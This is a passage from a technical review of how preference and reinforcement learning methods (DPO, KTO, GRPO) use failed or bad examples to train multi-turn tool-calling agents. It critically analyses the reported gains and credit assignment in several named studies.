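Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the control missing from HiTEC-KTO in *DiaTool-DPO*. They built 16,794 pairs of whole dialogues, with both dialogues in a pair starting from the same request. If the request lacks a required value, the model asks for it in the good dialogue and calls the function anyway in the bad one. If the request is complete, the model makes the call in the good dialogue and asks unnecessary questions or refuses in the bad one. In a smaller group of pairs, no function fits the request, and the model declines in the good dialogue.

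Some of the mistakes that DPO was meant to remove closely resemble attempt C. When a user asked to convert dollars to euros without giving an amount, the SFT model called the converter with 1,000. When a user asked for the tip on a $50 bill without giving a percentage, it replied that the user wanted to leave 10%. After DPO, the model asked for the missing number in both cases.

Jung and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model that had been through SFT on tool-use dialogues. They then trained one copy with SFT on the good dialogues only, and others with DPO on the pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on a Korean benchmark:

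| Further training | Makes the right call | Asks for a missing value | Declines when no function fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.9 | 82.6 |
| SFT on good dialogues | 45.7 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| DPO on pairs | 85.7 | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| DPO with adjustments | 85.7 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

Trained on the good dialogues alone, the model learned to ask and to decline, but it lost almost half of its accuracy on ordinary calls. DPO improved asking by the same amount without that loss. The adjustments in the last row correct for dialogue length, since dialogues with a question always have more turns. They also require a larger gap between good and bad dialogues.

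This is the clearest evidence in this section that bad examples can teach something that good ones do not. The good dialogues show that a model should sometimes ask and sometimes call, and each pair also shows which of the two is wrong for a particular request. Lack of practice at calling probably does not explain the loss, because nearly half of the good dialogues contain an immediate call.

Another possible explanation is that DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point. Jung and colleagues found that DPO also damaged ordinary calls when they lowered β, which lets the model drift further. They mainly used a fairly high β of 0.5, while SFT has no such restraint. Adding a penalty to SFT for drifting from the reference model would show how much of the benefit comes from the bad dialogues themselves.

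The benchmark is also small. The percentages fit a test with 70 calls, 36 requests with a missing value and 23 that no function can handle, and each result comes from one training run. The fall in correct calls is too large to dismiss, but the adjusted DPO model asked for the missing value in only four more requests than the SFT model did. On a different 8-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the share of impossible requests that the model declined from 91.3% to 82.6%, a difference of two requests.

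When Jung and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, DPO failed, and the Llama model made the right call only 2.9% of the time. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in 2024, when they trained models to ask the user or look for another tool instead of making a doubtful call. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of calls that were hallucinated was 50.8% before this training, 46.1% after DPO alone, 23.4% after SFT alone and 14.6% after SFT followed by DPO. DPO alone probably did so little because the model almost never chose the new alternatives by itself, so penalising bad calls mostly made other calls more likely. SFT made the alternatives common enough for DPO to reinforce them.

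### Which errors fell and which appeared

Adding bad examples to training most clearly reduced calls to unsuitable functions. In the When2Call experiment, these calls fell well below the level that SFT reached. Calls with missing values also fell sharply, but SFT on good examples achieved most of that reduction. HiTEC-KTO reduced format errors, though SFT might have done as well. There is little evidence that wrong values became rarer. HiTEC-KTO barely improved arguments in multi-step tasks, and neither When2Call nor DiaTool-DPO reports wrong values separately.

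Needless calls are harder to judge because most of these benchmarks leave them out. When2Call excludes any request that a model could answer without a tool. Repeated calls improved least of the four types of error that Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, SFT did not reliably reduce calls to suitable but unnecessary tools. *CARE-PO* (2026) found such low-value calls throughout the work of both models it examined, and attributes them to training that rewards a correct result without penalizing calls. A successful trajectory with three wasted searches gets a good label, so neither SFT on successes nor KTO with outcome labels discourages the searches. To discourage them, a developer would have to label each wasted call or penalize it in the reward.

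Training sometimes introduced new errors, such as the unnecessary refusals after RPO and answers given from memory. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on When2Call's decisions with GRPO. When the prompt offered no functions, the share of cases in which the model tried to call one fell from 41.5% to 5.7%. But unsupported direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. The model also became too reluctant to use tools in longer conversations, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 52.0% to 22.8%.

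Zhou and colleagues found that GRPO had made the model nearly as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones. They changed the reward so that a decision scored higher when the model gave the right response a higher probability than the wrong ones it had sampled. With this reward, unsupported direct answers fell to 5.1% and the multi-turn score recovered to 49.6%. The model called nonexistent functions 17.8% of the time, more often than after ordinary GRPO but less than half as often as before training.

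Training on failures can also make bad calls more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before using tools. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when it had no tool for a request, it invented one in 90.2% of responses, up from 34.8%. When the only available tool was irrelevant, it hallucinated in every response, up from 54.7%. The same training without written reasoning raised the two rates only to 41.4% and 63.6%, so Yin and colleagues link most of the increase to reasoning. They found that DPO could reduce these errors, but it also substantially lowered the model's performance on its tasks.

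## Locating the error in a multi-turn trajectory

A bad label on a single call applies only to that call, but an outcome label on a trajectory applies to every step. Labelling attempt B bad therefore penalises the correct lookup and search along with the update call that has the wrong date.

Labeling a whole trajectory good can also reinforce steps that were unnecessary or worked only by luck. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome.

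### What an outcome label teaches about each step

The problem affects most of the methods described so far. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out that when DPO compares whole trajectories, it gives every action the same supervision, regardless of what the action contributed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls in GRPO.

With enough attempts, some of the misplaced blame cancels out. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the booking, all with the same lookup, and two fail because of the wrong date. GRPO gives each success a weight of +0.58 and each failure a weight of −1.73. The weights on the lookup add up to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The right date gets only positive weights and the wrong date only negative ones.

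But if the eight lookups differ slightly, each one gets +0.58 or −1.73 depending on a date that the model writes two calls later. This makes real differences between steps hard to detect from outcomes alone. If one way of searching raised the chance of success from 70% to 80%, it would take about 150 attempts with each kind of search for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

Even with unlimited attempts, GRPO does not discourage needless steps, because a search that makes no difference to the outcome gets an average weight of zero. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) therefore treats segments of a trajectory as separate training episodes, so a bad tool call can get a negative weight even when the whole attempt succeeds.

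The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes outcome labels, which give the whole trajectory a single weight, as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to important early steps.

### How an early error affects later steps

A failed call stays in the model's context, along with its error message, so it can influence every later call even if it changed nothing in the database.

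In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and calculated how much of each run's history consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. Runs with no such text succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for runs where it filled at least 40% of the history.

Hard tasks could explain much of this gap, because they cause more errors and are also less likely to end in success. To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through. They then continued each run from the same state, with the same number of actions left, but with a changed history. In some versions they inserted failed actions that had changed nothing. In others they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points:

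| Turns inserted | Failed, a quarter of the way | Neutral, a quarter of the way | Failed, halfway | Neutral, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral ones did. That difference is much smaller than the 33-point gap between the two groups of runs, although a history that is 40% error text probably contains more than three failures. Three repetitions of the quarter-way experiment gave nearly the same results.

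Removing one existing failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The result for two failures comes from a different set of runs, and removing failures also shortens the history.

The measure covers only errors that the environment reports. The failed lookup in attempt C would count, but the wrong date in attempt B would not, because the database returned an ordinary confirmation. An error like this can still cause later ones. If the customer then asked for a hotel, the model would probably book the wrong night.

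In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether seeing a failed call makes small models more likely to repeat it. He gave six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the history of a task in a simulated office and measured the probability they gave to a particular wrong call out of four candidates. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the history included that call and its error message. If the models always chose the most likely token, they would produce the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure.

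Gumaan attributes 83% of the increase in a failed call's probability to the call's text being in the context. The call still became much more likely when he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, so misunderstood error messages were not the main cause. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call made no measurable difference to its probability, but replacing the call with a short description of the error almost eliminated exact repeats. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, so it may not apply to much larger agents.

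Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call from the history raised this to 80%, because a model that always picks the most likely token does the same thing again in the same context. Blocking the failed calls reduced repeats to 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%.

Deleting failures helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they used a larger model and the failures they deleted were not always the most recent step. Both studies suggest that correcting the first error in a trajectory is especially valuable, because later errors can partly result from it.

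Wang and colleagues used their finding to change GRPO. They gave each attempt a second score, the share of its tool calls that ran without an error. Comparing this score with those of other attempts at the same task produced a weight, which they combined with the usual weight for the outcome. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 31.4% of the time before training. After training, its average success rate over three training runs was 31.2% with the outcome weight alone and 41.4% with both weights.

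This method still gives every step in an attempt the same weight, so it does not locate the error. It helps because it separates clean attempts from messy ones when both succeed or both fail. Attempt B would get full marks for its calls, since they all ran.

### Pairs from the branches of a search tree

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early way to label single steps. It used the tasks and solutions from ToolBench, which cover 16,464 functions. ChatGPT had produced the solutions by searching: it made a call, read the result, and either continued or went back to an earlier point to try something else. Each search forms a tree in which most branches fail and one may reach an answer. ToolLLaMA, an earlier model, was trained only on the successful branches.

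Chen and colleagues followed each successful branch of the tree from the start. At each fork, they paired the call on that branch with a call that led off it. Both calls have the same history, so each pair isolates one decision. In one example, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a phone charger, and the model has already fetched the details and reviews. The better next call fetches the offers, and the worse one fetches the details again.

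For attempt B, the method would put the question, lookup and search in the prompt and compare an update call for 22 May with one for 21 May. The correct steps would then get no penalty.

The trees produced 69,393 pairs. Chen and colleagues considered pairing whole branches, but argued that this might only teach the model to tell right final answers from wrong ones. They also thought that a model that chooses one call at a time should learn the same way. They reported no experiment comparing the two approaches.

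These step labels still depend on outcomes. A call counts as worse if the branch that followed it failed, but the mistake may have come later. If ChatGPT made a sound search and then wrote the wrong date, the search could be labeled the worse call in a pair.

Chen and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B with SFT on 11,142 examples from successful branches, then with DPO on 8,202 pairs. They called the result TP-LLaMA. Both stages used only tasks whose trees had failed branches, so the kinds of task were the same. They repeated the experiment with three other models. The table gives the average pass rate over six groups of test tasks and the average number of steps per completed search:

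| Base model | Pass rate, SFT | Pass rate, SFT and DPO | Steps, SFT | Steps, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 32.06 | 22.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 27.22 | 22.39 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 35.68 | 24.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.47 | 0.65 | 22.46 | 14.97 |

The gains look large, but the test for passing was lenient. A run passed if the model called a function named "Finish with final answer" within 200 steps and its answer did not contain words such as "sorry", whether or not the answer was right. The model could give up by calling a different function, but giving up can appear in the training pairs only as the worse choice. DPO therefore directly trained the model to finish with an answer rather than give up, which is what the test rewarded.

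In one of the paper's examples, a user planning a film festival asked for award-winning films, a list of possible judges and a link to a particular video, but only the video service was working. The SFT model kept trying the broken services and then gave up. TP-LLaMA returned the link and passed. Its partial answer was more useful than none, but it did not complete the task.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report results under a revised test. A run passes if a GPT-3.5 judge decides that the answer resolves the request, or if the model gives a final answer and the judge decides that the available tools could not have solved the task. Under this test, DPO raised LLaMA-2-7B's average from 0.29 to 0.36 with one version of the judge and from 0.50 to 0.53 with another, gains of 7 and 3 points instead of 12. Limited access to the web services had left fewer valid test tasks, which may have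 hidden some of the benefit on complex ones.

The comparison also lacks a control for extra training. The DPO model trained for longer than the SFT model and saw more examples of good calls. Running SFT on the better call from each pair would have shown how much the worse calls added.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) applied a similar idea to complete runs. It built 161 preference pairs from the points where tool-calling runs diverged, filtered by whether the action was correct. On 375 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the original agent's average reward was 0.304, compared with 0.338 with a system that guides its choice of tools and 0.355 with both that system and DPO.

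The gain from DPO is about six tasks, and Tang evaluated 16 DPO configurations, so some of the gain could come from picking the best one. The most useful sign of a good checkpoint was a positive reward for the better examples. In DPO this means that the trained model gave them a higher probability than the reference model did, so it had avoided likelihood displacement.

### Building failed trajectories around real mistakes

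A developer can also build bad trajectories around known errors. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *Magnet* with three problems they had seen in multi-turn tool use. Models missed calls that a request implied but did not mention, lost track of values from earlier turns, and failed to ask when a function or value was missing.

To create tasks with these difficulties, they linked each function to others that could take its output as input, then took random walks through the links. A language model turned each series of functions into a conversation with correct calls. For example, a user asks for a distance in kilometres, but the distance function returns miles, so the model also has to call a unit converter.

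Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the good trajectories, with the correct calls in its prompt as hints. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these trajectories scored 33.38% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 18.88% when Gemini wrote them without hints.

To create the bad trajectories, Yin and colleagues had the fine-tuned model attempt each task ten times and used a judge model to find turns with wrong calls. They put those wrong calls into the prompt as misleading hints and had the fine-tuned model write a new trajectory. Because the errors came from the model itself, this method avoids the main weakness of HiTEC's planted errors, which is that the model in training may rarely make them.

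Yin and colleagues used 34,000 examples for SFT and 4,556 pairs for a multi-turn version of DPO. The results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in percent, were:

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | 5.38 |
| SFT on good examples | 26.50 | 33.38 |
| SFT, then DPO with planned errors | 27.75 | 37.88 |
| SFT, then DPO with random bad attempts | not reported | 36.25 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement. DPO added 1.25 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one, although the paper's text gives the second gain as 2.5 points. Planning the errors around known mistakes raised scores by 1.6 points more than using randomly sampled bad attempts. On tasks with a missing value, DPO raised the larger model's score from 32.0% to 35.5% but lowered the smaller model's from 27.5% to 26.0%.

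Differences this small may not be reliable. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested five models on BFCL with ten random seeds each, and multi-turn scores varied by up to about three points between seeds. Changing the format of the conversation history moved scores by six to eight points. Yin and colleagues used one prompt format throughout, so formatting should not affect their comparison. However, the smaller model's gain and the benefit of planned errors are both within the variation between seeds.

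Even the 4.5-point gain does not measure the effect of failures alone, because the second stage included an SFT term for the good trajectories. The good and bad trajectories also came from different models, so DPO may have learned partly from differences in style. Yin and colleagues knew which calls were wrong, and their method made those errors more prominent in the data. But the DPO loss compared whole trajectories, so the penalty was not limited to the wrong calls.

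### Salvaging good steps from failed runs

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, looked for good steps in failed runs. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that meets several conditions. GPT-4 made 11,338 attempts, and 4,106 succeeded. After training on those successes and then on its own, Llama-3-8B still couldn't solve about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed.

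On many of these tasks, the student bought an unsuitable item from the first page instead of going to the next page. GPT-4 had often gone to the next page but failed for another reason. Labeling GPT-4's whole attempt as bad would have discouraged the student from going to the next page, which it needed to learn to do.

To find such steps, Lan and colleagues restarted the student from up to five evenly spaced points in each of GPT-4's attempts. If the student succeeded from a later point, they treated the steps before that point as useful and added them to the SFT data, followed by the student's successful ending. In the flight example, they would restart the student just after attempt B's search. If the student then booked 22 May, the question, lookup and search would become training targets.

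The restarts can also locate an error. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, something probably went wrong between them. Lan and colleagues looked for a successful run that passed through the second point and trained the student only on the steps after that point, so that it could learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. In one run, GPT-3.5 selected a table lamp when the user wanted a wall lamp, then corrected this by going back to the search. Only the correction is worth learning.

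Lan and colleagues compared this method with several others on WebShop, on a smaller set of WebShop training data, and on ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments with longer tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Training | WebShop, full data | WebShop, less data | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all of the expert's attempts | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| SFT on the expert's successes | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
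| Negative-aware training | 37.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
| ETO (DPO on whole attempts) | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Repeated SFT on successes, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| With steps from failed runs | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| With GPT-3.5's attempts as well | 62.0 | 50.0 | not tested |

The fifth and sixth rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods gave the student six tries at each task per round. Using steps from failed runs added 4.8 to 6.0 points. Each gain is modest given the size of the tests, but the method that used these steps scored higher on all three.

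A model trained with ETO scored lower in every column than one trained with SFT on the expert's successes. ETO pairs the student's attempts with the expert's and uses DPO to push the student away from the worse of the two. Lan and colleagues' method, by contrast, never directly lowers the probability of an action. In this experiment, the model gained most from the parts of failed attempts that it could imitate.

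The method requires an environment that the developer can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but not in a live booking system. It can also wrongly credit the expert's steps, because one success after a restart is weak evidence that they helped. If the student had a 20% chance of succeeding from any point, with or without those steps, at least one of five restarts would succeed 67% of the time. Wrongly crediting the steps does limited harm, since the training example still ends in success.

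### Combining step labels with outcome labels

In reinforcement learning, a developer can give each turn its own reward. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a method called MT-GRPO, in which turn k of an attempt with K turns gets the weight

A(k) = T(k) + T(k+1) + … + T(K−1) + O

T is a turn's reward compared with the same turn in other attempts, and O is the outcome compared in the same way.

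Suppose attempts A and B are the only two in the group, and each has five turns: the question, the lookup, the search, the update and a closing message. Their rewards are equal until the update, where B gets −1. B also gets −1 for the outcome, so its update has a weight of −2. Its question, lookup and search also have weights of −2, because each turn's sum includes every later turn before the last. The closing message has a weight of −1. Rewarding turns this way avoids penalizing the steps after an error for that error, but it still penalizes the steps before it.

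Setlur and colleagues solve this by defining a step's advantage as the change it makes to the chance of success. Suppose that chance was 70% before attempt B's lookup, 72% after it, 75% after the search and 2% after the call with the wrong date. The three calls then have advantages of +2, +3 and −73 percentage points. Measuring these chances by restarting the model takes many extra attempts.

*TRACE* (2026) uses an estimate that takes less compute, for agents that search for answers to questions. After each tool result, a frozen model measures how likely the correct answer has become, and the change in that likelihood is the turn's credit. A search that finds the key evidence gets a large positive credit, a redundant one gets almost none, and one that leads the agent away from an answer it had already found gets a negative credit. The method needs a known answer, so it doesn't directly apply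 to booking tasks, where the goal is a change to a database.

A program that checks the database can only assess steps that change it. In attempt B, it could assess the update but not the lookup or the search. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) surveyed common benchmarks for multi-turn agents and found that this kind of check has limited coverage on all of them. The best, BFCL's turn-by-turn checker, reached only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is full coverage. The paper also found that, without new information about the steps, spreading credit for an outcome evenly across them worked better than using a simple rule to concentrate it on a few.

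Results from step rewards are mixed. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that rewarding turns separately clearly outperformed ordinary GRPO with the same data. But *Knowing When to Ask* notes that penalizing failed code made performance worse in ToRL, an earlier method for training models to use a code interpreter.

KTO can also use step labels. *Step-KTO* (2025), which trains models on mathematics, adds a second loss that labels each step good or bad and compares the step's log-ratio with a separate reference point. In attempt B, the lookup would be a good step in a bad trajectory. If both labels carried equal weight, they would cancel at the start of training, so the combined loss would not push down this correct call. It would push down the wrong update twice as hard as the trajectory label alone would.

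Outcome labels are still useful when individual steps are labeled. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* tested this on a 3-billion-parameter coding model, with labels for both individual functions and whole programs. Combining the two kinds of label worked best overall. Training on function labels alone matched ordinary KTO on one benchmark but did worse than the combined loss on three others. A program can fail even if its functions pass their own tests, just as an agent can make every tool call correctly and then tell the customer the wrong date.

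### Errors in the trajectories themselves

Both kinds of label are less useful if the recorded trajectories contain unnoticed mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on about 700 examples of either single-turn or multi-turn tool use. The original model scored 22.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the copy trained on single-turn data scored 20.2%, and the copy trained on multi-turn data scored 15.9%.

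They suggest the multi-turn data was noisy. An early turn marked correct may contain a poor decision that causes problems later, and such errors add up over a conversation. They did not test this explanation, and each result comes from a single training run.

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used more carefully filtered multi-turn data and a better system prompt. The prompt alone raised the original model's score from 22.7% to 37.2%, and reinforcement learning on the filtered data raised it to 39.4%.

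## Good and bad labels on whole trajectories in long tasks

Finding the wrong step in a long run takes extra attempts, a judge model or an environment that the developer can reset, so many developers label only the whole run. Two 2026 studies used whole-run labels to train agents with KTO after SFT, on tasks that each require many tool calls. One reported a small gain for a web search agent, and the other found no change for a shopping agent.

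### A web search agent

In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to answer questions that require long web searches. One of their sample questions asks when a film came out and identifies it only by three of its actors, each described by a different role. Any two of the actors appeared together in several films, so the agent has to identify all three and compare their careers to find *The Dark Knight Rises*, released in 2012.

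The models first went through SFT on filtered trajectories from teacher models. For KTO, Chen and colleagues used 10,672 labelled trajectories, half good and half bad. A good trajectory is complete, uses the tools correctly and ends in an answer that its evidence supports. The bad label covers many faults:

- a wrong or empty answer
- running out of time
- malformed tool calls
- a conclusion that the evidence does not support
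- settling early on a candidate that fits only some of the clues
- searching on after finding enough evidence

These labels contain more information than a check of the final answer, but each label still applies to the whole run, so the label on a failed run also covers any good searches in it.

Some of the trajectories came from earlier rounds of the search agent's own training. Others contrasted good runs by a stronger model with bad runs by a weaker one. KTO made two passes over the data with β at 0.1 and equal weights on good and bad examples. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained other copies with DPO on 7,080 pairs from the same pool. They tested every copy on the same 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web:

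| Model | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27B | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

KTO also made the agent run out of time more often, although timeouts had a bad label. The share of runs that timed out rose from 9.5% to 20.0% at 9B and from 15.5% to 26.0% at 27B. Combining these figures with the accuracy scores gives the outcome of all 200 runs, on the assumption that only a finished run can count as correct:

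| Outcome | 9B, SFT | 9B, KTO | 27B, SFT | 27B, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 | 114 | 130 | 133 |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 68 | 44 | 39 | 14 |
| Timed out | 19 | 40 | 31 | 52 |
| Ran out of context | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

KTO mostly replaced wrong answers with unfinished searches. When the larger model finished, it was right 90% of the time after KTO, up from 77%. Chen and colleagues say that KTO introduced a preference for self-checking, which would explain both changes. This could be an improvement for an airline's agent, because a customer whose request times out still has the original booking, while the customer in attempt B has a seat on the wrong day.

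The KTO formula may explain why the bad label on timeouts had so little effect. Runs that time out tend to be long. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens in such a run, making each one 0.3% less likely brings the log-ratio to −30. With β at 0.1 and the reference point at zero, the push against the run is then less than a fifth of its initial strength. Labels on shorter runs that ended in a wrong answer would keep their effect for longer. This is conjecture, since Chen and colleagues did not measure log-ratios by type of failure.

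### Could the gains be chance?

On 200 questions, a gain of 3.5 points is seven answers and a gain of 1.5 points is three. A score p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

A score of 53.5% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 13 at 9B, and from a loss of 8 to a gain of 11 at 27B.

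These ranges are probably too wide, because both versions answered the same questions. The gain depends only on the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, and KTO got seven more of these right than SFT did. If KTO had no effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either version. A 7 to 0 split in either direction would then happen 1.6% of the time, while a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 would happen about a third of the time. The gain at 9B passes the usual 5% threshold only if the two versions disagreed on nine questions or fewer, and two runs of the same agent could easily disagree on more than that.

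At 27B the gain cannot pass the threshold for statistical significance, because even a split of 3 to 0 would happen by chance 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues also say their figures do not establish statistical significance.

The increase in timeouts is much harder to attribute to chance. Timeouts rose by 21 at each model size, which is 3.0 standard errors at 9B and 2.6 at 27B. The decrease in wrong answers is just as clear if the assumption behind the table holds. KTO therefore changed how the agent behaved, but there is only weak evidence that it made the agent more accurate.

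Any real gain in accuracy might also have come from the good trajectories. The model was trained with KTO on 5,336 of them, and the study does not include a model given further SFT on these alone. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which used KTO to train agents in a simulated New York City, has no SFT baseline. SFT could have imitated the trajectories labelled good for KTO, but the paper omits the baseline because the simulation supplies no ideal demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that the improvements may not be due to KTO.

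### What online training added

Chen and colleagues continued from the KTO models with reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. Their method is related to GRPO and lets the agent compress its history when the context fills up, so a long search can continue. The 27B model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Questions | After KTO | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp sample | 200 | 66.5% | 75.5% |
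| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 289 | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| Seal-0 (conflicting search results) | 111 | 49.5% | 62.2% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch (Chinese) | 100 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Online training also reversed the increase in timeouts. At 27B, only 4.5% of runs timed out and the average run fell from 51.4 rounds after SFT to 46.8, but the model gave 11 fewer correct answers on BrowseComp-ZH. At 9B, timeouts almost disappeared, but the average run grew from 61.5 rounds after SFT to 98.5.

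Training on fresh attempts did not always help. Two simpler versions of the online method, one without compression and one without the adjustments for it, scored lower than the KTO model on all four tests. Chen and colleagues did not try online training straight after SFT, so it is unclear whether the KTO stage helped.

### A shopping agent

*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ShoppingBench, a benchmark in which an agent searches a product catalogue and recommends an item. A customer might want a black waist bag under $20 from a shop rated at least 4.5 stars. The agent succeeds only if its recommendation meets every requirement.

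In the last of several rounds of SFT, the model imitated successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had solved about 210 of the 498 problems it attempted. Bansal and colleagues then trained the model with KTO on runs from the same teacher, labeled good or bad. The model had already trained on the good runs during SFT, so only the bad ones were new.

The model solved 32 of 75 test tasks both before and after KTO. Its success rate rose by 4.3 percentage points on tasks with vouchers, fell by 3.6 points on tasks about single products, and did not change on tasks about shops. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as KTO moving probability between solutions without adding new abilities. However, the changes are consistent with one more success in 23 voucher tasks and one fewer in 28 product tasks, which is too little evidence to support any interpretation.

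A second KTO run, with β lowered from 0.02 to 0.01 and two passes over the data instead of one, scored 35.1%. (That figure matches 26 successes out of 74, but no whole number out of 75.) The drop is about six problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so chance could explain it too. Bansal and colleagues report that the model got worse on every type of task, and they kept the pre-KTO model as their final version.

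### The claim about negative gradients

In the last stage of training, Bansal and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They call this "the only stage that can apply a negative gradient" to systematic failures, and say that KTO learns only from groups of attempts with at least one success.

Neither statement is true of KTO. Its loss term for bad outputs produces a negative gradient, and because it scores each output separately, it can learn from a problem on which every attempt failed. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO and Dr. GRPO need both successful and failed attempts at a problem to learn from it.

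Bansal and colleagues got around this in their third try at reinforcement learning by also rewarding tool calls that matched the teacher's, so two failed attempts could earn different rewards. Over 20 training steps, invented product identifiers fell from 14 to zero, and a score for meeting the customer's requirements rose from 0.02 to 0.42. The model still did not find the exact product in any of these attempts.

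It would be reasonable to claim only that KTO lowered the probability of Sonnet's failures, which may not have included the student's own habitual mistakes. This limitation comes from the choice of data, and training with KTO on the student's own failed runs would have avoided it.

### Do the two studies disagree?

| | Search agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 9B and 27B | 4B |
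| Labelled runs | 10,672, half of them good | Drawn from 498 attempts, about 210 good |
| Source of the runs | The agent itself and stronger models | One stronger model |
| Grounds for a bad label | Many faults in the answer or the search | Breaking a rule of the task |
| β | 0.1 | 0.02, then 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Change after KTO | +7 and +3 answers out of 200 | 0 out of 75, then about −6 |

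The results of the two main experiments are compatible. If KTO had improved the shopping agent by 3.5 points, the agent would have solved two or three more of the 75 test problems, a difference too small to detect reliably. KTO could have had the same small effect in both studies, or no effect on accuracy in either.

If the effects do differ, the reason is unknown, because neither study varied these settings one at a time. Model size is a doubtful explanation, since the smaller search model gained more answers than the larger one. Lack of room for improvement is also an unlikely explanation. With random sampling, the shopping agent solved 34.8% of problems in one attempt and 53.3% in at least one of eight attempts, so it could already solve more problems than it usually did. The search agent also had room to improve, since it later gained from online training. The source of the labelled runs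 is a more promising explanation, and a study of a game has tested it.

### Werewolf and the source of the labels

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play a nine-player version, first with SFT on strategy guides and 331 games by experienced players, and then with KTO.

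Their main method labels single actions. A witch who poisons a werewolf gets a good label, for example, and a speech often gets a bad one if the other players then vote the speaker out. To find out which games work best as training data, Ye and colleagues compared 14-billion-parameter models:

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 49.9% |
| KTO on the experts' recorded games | 37.4% |
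| KTO on games against copies of itself | 48.3% |
| KTO on games against many different models | 53.4% |

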